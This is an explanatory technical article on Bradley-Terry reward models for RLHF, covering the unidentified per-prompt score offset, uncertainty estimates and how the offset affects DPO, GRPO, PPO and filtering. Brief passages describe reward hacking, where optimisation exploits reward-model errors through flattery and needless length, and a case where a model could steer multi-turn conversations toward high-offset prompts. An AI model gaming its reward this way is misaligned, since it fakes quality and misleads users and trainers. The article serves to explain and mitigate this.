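# Pointwise and pairwise Bradley-Terry reward models: the unidentified offset and its effect on uncertainty estimates

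## What are pointwise and pairwise reward models?

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like a language model's answer. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its output as the training signal for the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

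Reward models come in two common designs. A pointwise reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a score. A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the log-odds that people prefer the first, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that they do to the probability that they don't. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Both designs usually learn from the same data, and the choice between them matters most when someone wants to know how much to trust the output.

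### Preference data

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the answer an annotator chose and the answer they rejected. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a medical prompt with two answers, one cautious and open about its uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The annotator picks the cautious one. The dataset records only that choice, not how much the annotator valued caution or how much extra length they would have accepted to get it.

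Annotators are asked only to compare answers because comparing is easier than scoring. As Zhao points out, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. Some datasets do contain absolute ratings of single answers, but these are scarcer because they need detailed scoring rules and more labour. Comparisons are plentiful. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study that compares ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models, trained models on three public collections of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and some of these models started from reward models already trained on about 26 million pairs. Another language model or an automatic checker can also supply the labels instead of a person.

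These labels are judgements, and they depend on how people made them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions instructions, cultural context and time pressure as influences, and notes that a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The choice of rejected answers also affects what a reward model learns. If they are all obviously bad, the model can learn to avoid crude failures but learn very little about subtle factual errors.

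### The Bradley-Terry model and the pointwise loss

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in a paper on ranking by paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer, the rule becomes

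P(y1 preferred to y2, given x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 in 100 annotators would choose the first answer. The strengths give the same result, since e^2.0 is about 7.39, e^0.5 is about 1.65, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) is about 0.82. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

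Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With the scores above, the loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose the answer that scored 2.0, and about 1.70 if the annotator chose the other one. The gradients of the loss with respect to the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally. The size of each gradient is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so less likely choices produce larger corrections. Here it is 0.18 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 0.82 if the annotator chose the other.

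This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with a score difference in place of the usual weighted sum of input features. If the score is itself a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), then the difference between two scores is w · (h(x, y1) − h(x, y2)), and fitting w to preference data is exactly logistic regression on the differences of features, with no intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this reading to work by Böckenholt in 1988. It also warns that the classical theory does not carry over directly to language models, where one network has to score every possible prompt and answer. In a large reward model, training adjusts the features h along with the weights, but the last step of the calculation stays the same.

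The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer to a given prompt can be scored with a single number, which rules out cycles. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the model has to predict that most prefer A to C. In a real group of annotators, most may prefer C to A. Zhao recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a messier process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

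### One answer in, or two

Both designs start from a pretrained language model. In the pointwise design, the network takes as input the prompt x followed by one answer y. It produces a vector (a list of numbers) at each token, or word fragment, and the vector at the last token summarizes the whole text. A small linear layer, the head, turns that vector into one number, the score r(x, y). During training, the same network processes the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the loss compares their scores. After training, the model can score a single answer without a second one for comparison.

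A pairwise model takes the prompt and both answers together as one text. The head again turns the vector at the last token into one number, but this number, p(x, y1, y2), describes the pair. Training puts p directly into the sigmoid, where a pointwise model would use the difference between two scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a well-trained p estimates the true reward difference between the two answers. If people choose differently, p can differ from that quantity, because the design doesn't require p to be one score minus another. A pairwise model can't score a single answer on its own.

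Pointwise and pairwise reward models are both quick to run, because the network reads its input once and outputs a number. Another kind of evaluator, usually called an LLM judge, is a full language model that is given the two answers and instructions, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. Strong judges are often more accurate on unfamiliar material, but they are much slower.

### How the score steers a language model

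Once the reward model is ready, the language model generates answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Left alone, this process would drag the language model a long way from ordinary language in search of points. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model).

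The reference model is typically the language model as it was before this stage, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this distance. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability that the reference model gives to each answer by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model finds the answers with scores 2.0 and 0.5 equally likely, the best policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 4.5 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 20 times as often when β is 0.5. With a low β, a modest difference in score therefore causes a large change in behaviour, even if the difference is due to an error in the score.

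A reward model is certain to make errors, because no set of comparisons covers everything a language model might write. Optimisation tends to steer the language model towards answers that exploit these errors, so the scores keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery of the user and needless length among its documented forms. A standard reward model outputs only a single number, which doesn't show whether an answer is familiar or strange to the model, so researchers are interested in estimating how uncertain that number is.

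### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data could reduce it. Suppose the training pairs are nearly all everyday conversation and the reward model has to compare two proofs in number theory. Several reward models, trained on the same pairs from different random starting points, may well rank the proofs differently. Adding a few thousand labelled pairs of proofs to the training data would probably reduce these differences.

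Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a film, and annotators split evenly between an answer that is two sentences long and one that is two paragraphs long. More labels would confirm that the split is even, but they would not help predict which answer the next annotator will choose.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same average prediction. Two reward models that both predict a probability of 0.5 for some pair average 0.5, and so do two that predict 0.95 and 0.05. A standard formula, which *RewardUQ* sets out for preference data, distinguishes these cases by splitting the variance of the label into two parts. The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability p across the plausible models, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) across those models. When both models predict 0.5, the epistemic part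 is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. When they predict 0.95 and 0.05, the epistemic part is about 0.20 and the aleatoric part is about 0.05.

The source of randomness depends on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* makes the more common assumption that the true reward is a fixed function and only the annotator's choice between the two answers is random. Under this assumption, any uncertainty about a score is epistemic. Some other methods treat the reward itself as noisy, so uncertainty about a score can also be aleatoric.

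*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the reward signal as uncertain for two reasons: the reward model is applied to cases that were not in its training data, and the human labels it was trained on are noisy and inconsistent.

### What uncertainty estimates are for

The most direct use of uncertainty estimates is to penalise doubtful rewards during training. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose four models give answer A the scores 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B the scores 1.0, 1.0, 4.0 and 4.0. B has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0. One cautious rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance of B's scores is 3, so with a multiple of one half B drops to 1.0, while A stays close to 2.0. A harsher rule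 takes the lowest score in the ensemble, which also puts A ahead, 1.9 to 1.0. Hahami and colleagues show that the plain average, the variance penalty and the minimum are all limits or approximations of one formula, and differ in their assumptions about how adversarial the errors are. They add that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also uses uncertainty estimates during training, but to change how much weight each reward carries in the update of the language model.

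Uncertainty can also guide the choice of which pairs to label. Annotation is expensive, and labelling a pair that the reward model already predicts well improves the model little. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to decide which answers to send for annotation, and reports results as good as or better than those of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a selection rule based partly on uncertainty with random choice at matched labelling budgets, and found random choice hard to beat.

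A newer use of uncertainty estimates is to send hard cases to a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues use a fast pairwise preference model for comparisons where its uncertainty is low and pass the others to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On RewardBench, a standard test set of 2,985 pairs, the preference model alone took 107 seconds, while sending every pair to the judge took 1,113. They route by epistemic uncertainty only. When annotators are themselves split, neither a stronger judge nor another label adds much. Using an estimate that doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from annotator disagreement therefore wastes money on judge calls and labels for those pairs.

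A pointwise reward model learns from a loss that depends only on the differences between scores. Yet many methods, including those that *RewardUQ* compares, put an error bar on each individual score.

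## Why do preference pairs not fix a pointwise score?

Preference data determine the difference between the scores of two answers to a prompt, but not the scores themselves. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, this constant, called the offset s(x), can differ from one prompt to the next.

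### The proof

Take any score function r and build another one, r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + s(x), where s(x) can be any function of the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt,

r'(x, y1) − r'(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + s(x) − r(x, y2) − s(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The Bradley-Terry probability is the sigmoid of this difference, so r and r' predict the same probability for every pair and have the same loss on every dataset. Ranking more than two answers doesn't distinguish them either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for rankings of any length under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials over the remaining answers, including the chosen one. Adding s(x) to every score multiplies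 the top and bottom of this fraction by e^s(x), which cancels.

The converse also holds. Suppose r and r' give the same probability for every pair of answers to prompt x. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so it never turns two different numbers into the same probability. Equal probabilities therefore mean equal differences:

r'(x, y1) − r'(x, y2) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

Rearranging gives

r'(x, y1) − r(x, y1) = r'(x, y2) − r(x, y2).

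The left side depends only on y1 and the right side only on y2, yet they are equal for every y1 and y2. So the gap between r' and r is the same for every answer to x, and that gap is s(x). *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) restates this result in terms of training. If the data cover all the answers, the loss is minimized exactly when the fitted reward equals the true one plus a constant.

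Unlimited preference data would therefore identify every reward difference within a prompt but would not constrain s(x). Xu and colleagues point out that, even with infinite data, nobody can guarantee which of the equivalent score functions training will return.

The table below shows two models that look very different but predict the same choices.

| Prompt | Answer | Model A | Model B | B minus A | Probability of preferring the first answer, both models |
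|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | second | 0.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | first | 1.0 | 6.0 | +5.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | second | 0.0 | 5.0 | +5.0 | 0.73 |

Model A gives its highest score to an answer to prompt 1, and Model B gives its highest score to an answer to prompt 2. Comparing answers to the same prompt can't show which model is right. Subtracting one constant from all of Model B's scores wouldn't make the models agree either, because their scores differ by −3 on one prompt and +5 on the other.

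### Which comparisons link which scores

The converse requires the two functions to agree on every pair of answers to a prompt, but annotators label only some pairs. The comparison graph has a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that annotators compared. If two score functions give the same probability for a compared pair, they differ by the same amount on both answers. If they match on every compared pair, they therefore differ by the same amount on all answers that a path of lines connects. These answers form a connected component, and each component has exactly one free constant.

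Suppose a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, and annotators compare A with B and C with D. The comparison graph then has two components. The data determine the difference between A and B and the difference between C and D, but adding 10 to the scores of both C and D changes no prediction for the compared pairs. Comparing B with C would join the components and leave one undetermined constant for the whole prompt. In general, n answers in k components have n − k independent differences that the data can determine and k constants that they can't. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to a comparison graph. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that if the graph is disconnected, no amount of data will rank items from different components.

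Scores in two components joined by only a few labels can still be compared, though imprecisely. Suppose B and C are the only labeled pair that joins the components, and annotators label it m times, choosing B with probability p. The standard error of the estimated difference between their scores is about 1/√(m·p(1 − p)). If p is 0.5, ten labels give a standard error of about 0.63, and a thousand give about 0.063. This is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. With no labels for any pair that joins the components, the difference can't be estimated, even if annotators compare A with B a million times. When labels do join them, the estimation error depends on how efficiently information travels through the comparison graph, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains.

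Statisticians usually remove the free constant by convention, either setting the score of one reference item to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The choice affects the error bars. Suppose the estimated difference between two answers' scores has variance v. If the first answer is the reference, its score has variance 0 and the other's has variance v. If the scores sum to zero, each is half the difference, up to sign, and has variance v/4. The variance of the difference is v in both cases. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of any linear rule that removes the constant. They also found that a badly chosen reference item can add its uncertainty to all the other scores.

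### One labelled pair per prompt

Preference datasets for reward models compare each item far less often than the tournaments that the Bradley-Terry model was built for. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts them with a public chatbot arena, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward dataset, annotators compare each answer only once. A dataset with 62,000 prompts and one pair of answers for each has 124,000 scores to estimate. Its comparison graph consists of 62,000 disconnected pairs, so the labels provide information about the score difference within each pair but leave one additive constant per pair undetermined.

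Reward models can handle such sparse data because they compute every score with one function of the prompt and answer's features, rather than estimating a separate number for each answer. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of learning preference strength, distinguishes this structured setting of RLHF from the classical setting, which has a fixed list of items. In the structured setting, the function's weights are the only link between scores for different prompts.

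Suppose a reward model scores an answer as w times the number of correct facts in it, and annotators' choices between answers to the same prompt, over many prompts, give w = 0.75. If the answers to prompt 1 contain 3 facts and 1 fact, they score 2.25 and 0.75. If the answers to prompt 2 contain 9 and 8 facts, they score 6.75 and 6.0. The model has no free offset, because adding a different constant for each prompt would break the scoring rule. It therefore ranks both answers to prompt 2 above both answers to prompt 1, although nobody compared them. That ranking comes from the assumption that a fact is worth the same for every prompt and that nothing else matters.

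Suppose the model has a second feature, the length of the prompt, with its own weight v. Both answers to a prompt have the same value for this feature, so v cancels in every comparison and can be any number. The scores for long prompts can therefore rise or fall by any amount relative to those for short ones. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a study of how to personalise language models to individual users, gives the general rule for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Two sets of weights predict the same choices exactly when they give the same score difference for every pair of compared answers. If the feature differences between compared answers span the whole feature space, the choices identify all the weights. A feature that depends only on the prompt always has a difference of zero, so choices can't identify its weight.

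A small model with fixed features can have well-determined scores even though the labels never compare responses to different prompts. A large network is less constrained because it learns its own features and can represent a wide range of functions of the prompt alone, so the relationship between its scores on different prompts depends on its architecture and training.

### Ford's condition

Identification concerns what unlimited data would determine. With a finite dataset, best-fitting scores may not exist even when the comparison graph is connected. If annotators compare two answers four times and the first wins three, the best-fitting score difference is ln 3, about 1.10. If the first wins all four, every increase in the difference improves the fit, so no finite value is best.

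In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. gave the necessary and sufficient condition for the best-fitting scores to be finite and unique once a convention has removed the free constant. However the items are split into two non-empty groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. Equivalently, if each line in the graph is replaced with an arrow from winner to loser, it must be possible to travel from any item to any other by following the arrows. Mathematicians call this property strong connectedness.

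*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes the two ways the condition can fail. If nobody ever compared items in group A with items in group B, there is no basis for rating one group against the other. If the groups were compared and A won every time, doubling the strengths of all the items in A always improves the fit. Each doubling adds about 0.69 to those items' scores, so the scores can grow without limit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) derives the fitted probabilities in these cases. If a chain of wins leads from one item to another but no chain leads back, the fitted probability that the first beats the second is 1. If no chain runs in either direction, every probability from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

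A prompt with two answers and one label always fails Ford's condition, because the rejected answer has never beaten the chosen one. If each answer had its own free score, the two scores would move apart without limit, and their average would stay undetermined. Shared weights relax this condition, which Butler and Whelan explain is a special case of a condition for logistic regression in general. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the best-fitting weights stay finite unless some set of weights ranks at least one labelled pair correctly and none incorrectly, with ties allowed. Such weights are less likely to exist when annotators disagree about similar pairs.

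A common remedy is a ridge penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the squares of the scores. Fang and colleagues note that it guarantees a unique finite solution whatever the comparison outcomes. The penalty also sets the offset, regardless of the labels, because the sum of squares within a component is smallest when the scores average zero.

### What sets the offset in a trained network

The head of a pointwise reward model may add a single number, the bias b, to its weighted sum of features, w · h(x, y). The bias adds the same amount to both scores in a pair:

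w · h(x, chosen) + b − w · h(x, rejected) − b = w · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)).

The loss doesn't contain the offset b, so its gradient with respect to b is zero for every pair throughout training. The gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite, and b receives their sum. The weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt also gets zero gradient. More generally, the gradient has no component along any change to the network's weights that would move the two scores in each training pair by the same amount.

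These quantities therefore keep their initial values unless something other than the preference loss changes them. The usual candidate is weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, in a common version by multiplying it by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, 5,000 steps would shrink a weight that gets no gradient by about 0.5 per cent, so its final value would depend almost entirely on initialisation.

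The offset can still move during training, because the same weights affect both differences and averages. Suppose h has two entries, (2, 1) for a chosen answer and (1, 1) for the rejected one. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes w in the direction of their difference, (1, 0), so the chosen score rises by 0.2 and the rejected score by 0.1. The gradients of the loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, but both scores rise because they share the weight that changed. The difference grows by 0.1, which lowers the loss, and the average rises by 0.15 as a side effect.

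The same step also changes scores on other prompts. If both answers to another prompt have 3 as their first entry, both scores rise by 0.3. The predicted preference between them doesn't change, so no later label for that pair will reverse the increase. Two training runs that use the same pairs in a different order, or start from different weights, can therefore finish with different offsets and nearly identical predictions.

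Developers can add a term to the loss that depends on the offset. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward model ensembles, adds a small multiple of (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. If a pair has its own free constant, even a tiny multiple fixes that constant, because the preference loss doesn't depend on it. This centres the pair's scores on zero, but the choice of zero is a convention.

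### Offset and scale

Preference pairs can identify the scale of Bradley-Terry scores but not their offset. If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the model predicts that the first is preferred with probability 0.82. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, but doubling them raises it to 0.95, and enough labels would show which probability is right.

Preference pairs identify the scale of the score only because the model assumes a fixed amount of noise in annotators' choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* derives the Bradley-Terry formula by supposing that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer, and that the difference between two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Because the standard distribution has a fixed spread, it sets the unit of the score. If the biases were twice as large and the true values twice as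 far apart, annotators would make the same choices. *The Missing Coefficients* expresses the amount of noise as a temperature, and shows that only the ratio of the reward weights to the temperature affects the choices. An ordinary reward model sets the temperature to 1. This fixes the same unit for every prompt, but the offset can still differ between prompts.

The unit has a consistent meaning only if the noise is equally large everywhere. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference times an attention multiplier for that pair, plus a default tendency to favour one of the answers. Suppose the observed log-odds are 1.5 in favour of the first answer. With full attention, a reward difference of 1.5 and no default would produce them, but so would a reward difference of −2 and a default of 3.5. If every pair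 can have its own multiplier and default, any rewards can fit any set of choices, so the data don't determine which answer is better. The offset is a milder problem, but it remains even when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds exactly.

The scale can also grow without limit on a finite dataset. If some setting of the weights ranks every chosen answer above its rejected partner (the data are perfectly separable), multiplying all the scores by a larger number always lowers the loss. For one pair with a difference of 1.5 in the right direction, the loss is 0.20. Doubling the difference cuts it to 0.049, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.0025. With such data, only early stopping or a penalty on large weights keeps the scores finite. If a few annotators had chosen the other answer, their labels would limit the difference, but no preference label can limit the offset.

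Large differences are hard to estimate even when they are finite. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves a bound on the error in the difference between two scores from a neural reward model trained on comparisons. It does not bound the error in either score alone. The bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is a probability between the true and predicted ones, so it becomes loose when one answer is strongly preferred. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probability corresponds to an error of about 0.04 in the reward difference when p is 0.5, about 0.2 when p is 0.95, and about 1 when p is 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. Their theory allows the two answers to belong to different prompts, which would link the offsets, but most datasets contain no such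 comparisons.

### How large are the offsets in practice?

The proof shows that offsets can differ between prompts and between models, but not that they differ by much, and published measurements are hard to find. Xu and colleagues say only that high variance in an ensemble could mean genuine uncertainty or convergence to different but equivalent solutions.

A rough calculation suggests that offsets needn't be small. Suppose h has 4,096 entries, each of size about 1, and the head starts with independent random weights that have a standard deviation of 0.02. The starting score for an answer then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √4,096, or about 1.3, across random seeds. Two answers to the same prompt often have similar values of h, so they share much of this starting score. Training removes the shared part only by accident, and 1.3 is nearly as large as the score difference of 1.5 that gives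 the higher-scored answer an 82 per cent chance of being preferred. Models that start from the same trained head would not have this initial spread.

One could measure the offset's actual spread simply by training several reward models that differ only in their random seed, scoring the same set of answers to each prompt with every model, and averaging each model's scores within each prompt. Preference data don't determine these averages, so their spread across models is the spread of the offset. Part of it may come from a constant that a model adds to all its scores, which one can remove by subtracting the model's overall average. The rest varies from prompt to prompt, and one can compare it with how much the models disagree about reward differences.

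If a single model's scores average 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, the first prompt may have better answers, or the model may have a larger offset there. The scores alone can't show which. Telling the two apart would take absolute ratings or comparisons between answers to different prompts.

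## When does the offset matter for training a language model?

The offset has no effect on a method that uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. It matters when a method compares scores for different prompts or relies on an inaccurate prediction of a prompt's typical score.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Adding s(x) changes all n scores by the same amount, so the same answer still has the highest score. Models A and B, whose scores differ by −3 on one prompt and +5 on the other, therefore pick the same answer to each prompt. They also get the same accuracy on a test set like RewardBench, where the two answers in each pair share a prompt.

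The offsets cancel in the difference between two language models' average scores if both answer the same prompts. Otherwise, one language model may have a higher average only because its prompts have larger offsets.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Under the usual objective, with its Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, the best policy (the language model's probabilities for each answer) is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

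where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. Adding s(x) to every score multiplies the numerator by e^(s(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels, as *Direct Preference Optimization* proves. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model finds two answers equally likely. Model A's scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the answers probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, and so do Model B's scores of −1.0 and −2.5.

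A real network may not be able to represent this ideal policy, but the offset still doesn't change which policy is best. It shifts the objective by the average of s(x) over the training prompts, which is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't affect which prompts are used.

The offset s(x) can matter in conversations with several turns if training scores each turn separately and adds up the scores. The prompt for the second turn includes the language model's first answer, so the model can gain reward by steering the conversation towards prompts with large offsets. OpenAI's InstructGPT avoided this problem because each training episode consisted of one customer prompt and one answer (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

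### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts by rearranging the formula for the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires summing over every possible answer. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it acts as an offset and cancels in the difference between two scores. Because preference data don't determine the offset, DPO can ignore this term and compute the Bradley-Terry loss using only probabilities from the two language models.

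The first term on the right is DPO's implicit score. Its offset is fixed because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. In the example with two equally likely answers, the scores from Models A and B both convert to implicit scores of 0.49 and −1.01. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent reward functions includes one with the form of an implicit score. The offset is still a convention, so implicit scores are no better than ordinary ones for comparing answers to different prompts.

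### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning approaches the best policy in small steps. After each scored answer, the algorithm changes the language model's weights in proportion to the score times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Averaged over all answers, this is the policy gradient. Adding s(x) to the scores adds

s(x) · Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = s(x) · Σ ∇π(y | x) = s(x) · ∇1 = 0,

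because the probabilities always sum to one. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, rewrite the exact gradient so that scores enter only as differences between two answers to the same prompt.

The offset cancels in the average over all answers, but not in the gradient from a single sampled answer. Suppose a language model picks the first of two answers with probability σ(w), where w = 0. The slope of the log-probability in w is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying these slopes by scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gives sampled gradients of 1.0 and −0.25, which average 0.375. Adding 10 to both scores changes the gradients to 6.0 and −5.25. The average is still 0.375, but the standard deviation rises from 0.625 to 5.625, so estimating the average with the same precision takes 81 times as many samples.

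Algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from each score. The baseline depends only on the prompt, so, like an offset, it leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the example, subtracting the average score makes the sampled gradient 0.375 for either answer, with or without the extra 10. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

Some algorithms estimate the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues use RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts from each score the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robotics study, gives the formula:

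advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In both methods, the offset cancels exactly in every group, however few answers it contains.

GRPO also removes the scale of the scores, which preference data do identify. If a group has two answers, their advantages are very close to +1 and −1 whether their scores differ by 1.5 or by 0.15. The reward model would predict that the higher-scoring answer is preferred 82 per cent of the time in the first case and 54 per cent in the second.

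### Filtering answers with one threshold

Developers can use a reward model to filter training data, keeping only answers that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, Model A keeps only the first answer to prompt 1, and Model B keeps only the two answers to prompt 2. The filtered datasets share no answers, even though the two models predict the same preferences. A product that sends every answer below a fixed score to human reviewers has the same problem. Wu and colleagues advise against directly comparing scores for different prompts.

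A single threshold makes more sense when the reward model learned from absolute labels. *Helping or Herding?* notes that reward models trained on absolute labels, such as toxicity and factuality annotations, have no free offset.

With preference data, developers can set a separate threshold for each prompt. One method in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of image generators, set the threshold at a percentile of the rewards for each prompt. Keeping the better half of the answers to each prompt would select the same answers under Models A and B, but it would keep half of them even when every answer is bad.

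### Normalising rewards over a mixed batch

Many training pipelines normalise rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) computes both over the batch that contains the answer. Its rewards come from a verifier that checks whether answers are correct, so they have no free offset. But Bradley-Terry scores have a free offset for each prompt, so scores in a batch with several prompts can have different offsets. The table shows the result of normalising over such a batch for the four answers that Models A and B scored.

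| Prompt | Answer | Model A, normalised over the batch | Model B, normalised over the batch | Either model, normalised within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1.52 | −0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1 | second | −0.51 | −1.19 | −1.00 |
| 2 | first | 0.17 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | second | −1.18 | 0.85 | −1.00 |

With Model B, training makes the better answer to prompt 1 less likely and the worse answer to prompt 2 more likely. These errors largely average out over many samples, because subtracting the wrong baseline mainly adds noise.

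Dividing by the batch's standard deviation causes a problem that more samples wouldn't fix. The offsets inflate the standard deviation of Model B's rewards, so the gap between the two answers to prompt 1 is 0.41 with Model B, compared with 2.03 with Model A. If the KL penalty stays the same size, using Model B has the same effect as making β about five times larger, so the language model learns less from the preferences.

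### PPO and its value function

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, usually uses a second network, called the critic or value function V, as its baseline. The critic predicts the answer's score from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. In the simplest case, the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x). If a developer replaces Model A with Model B, the critic's predictions must fall by 3 on prompt 1 and rise by 5 on prompt 2 to keep the advantages the same.

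Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if two reward functions that differ only by an offset produce identical updates from the same prompts and answers. They prove that PPO is not invariant when training starts with the same critic for both reward functions. The reward model scores only complete answers, so the score arrives with the last token. PPO uses generalised advantage estimation to pass the score back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by λγ for each step back, where λ and γ are settings between 0 and 1. If the critic doesn't change, adding an offset s(x) to the score adds s(x) times a power of λγ to every token's advantage. A large enough offset can therefore change the sign of any advantage.

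When λγ is less than 1, this error doesn't average out. At 0.95, a token 50 steps from the end receives about 8 per cent of the offset, and one 10 steps from the end receives about 60 per cent. A positive offset the critic has missed therefore favours tokens that end the answer sooner, and a negative one favours tokens that prolong it. Even when λγ is 1, PPO's clipping can stop the errors from cancelling, because the limit on how far each update can change a token's probability depends on the sign of the advantage.

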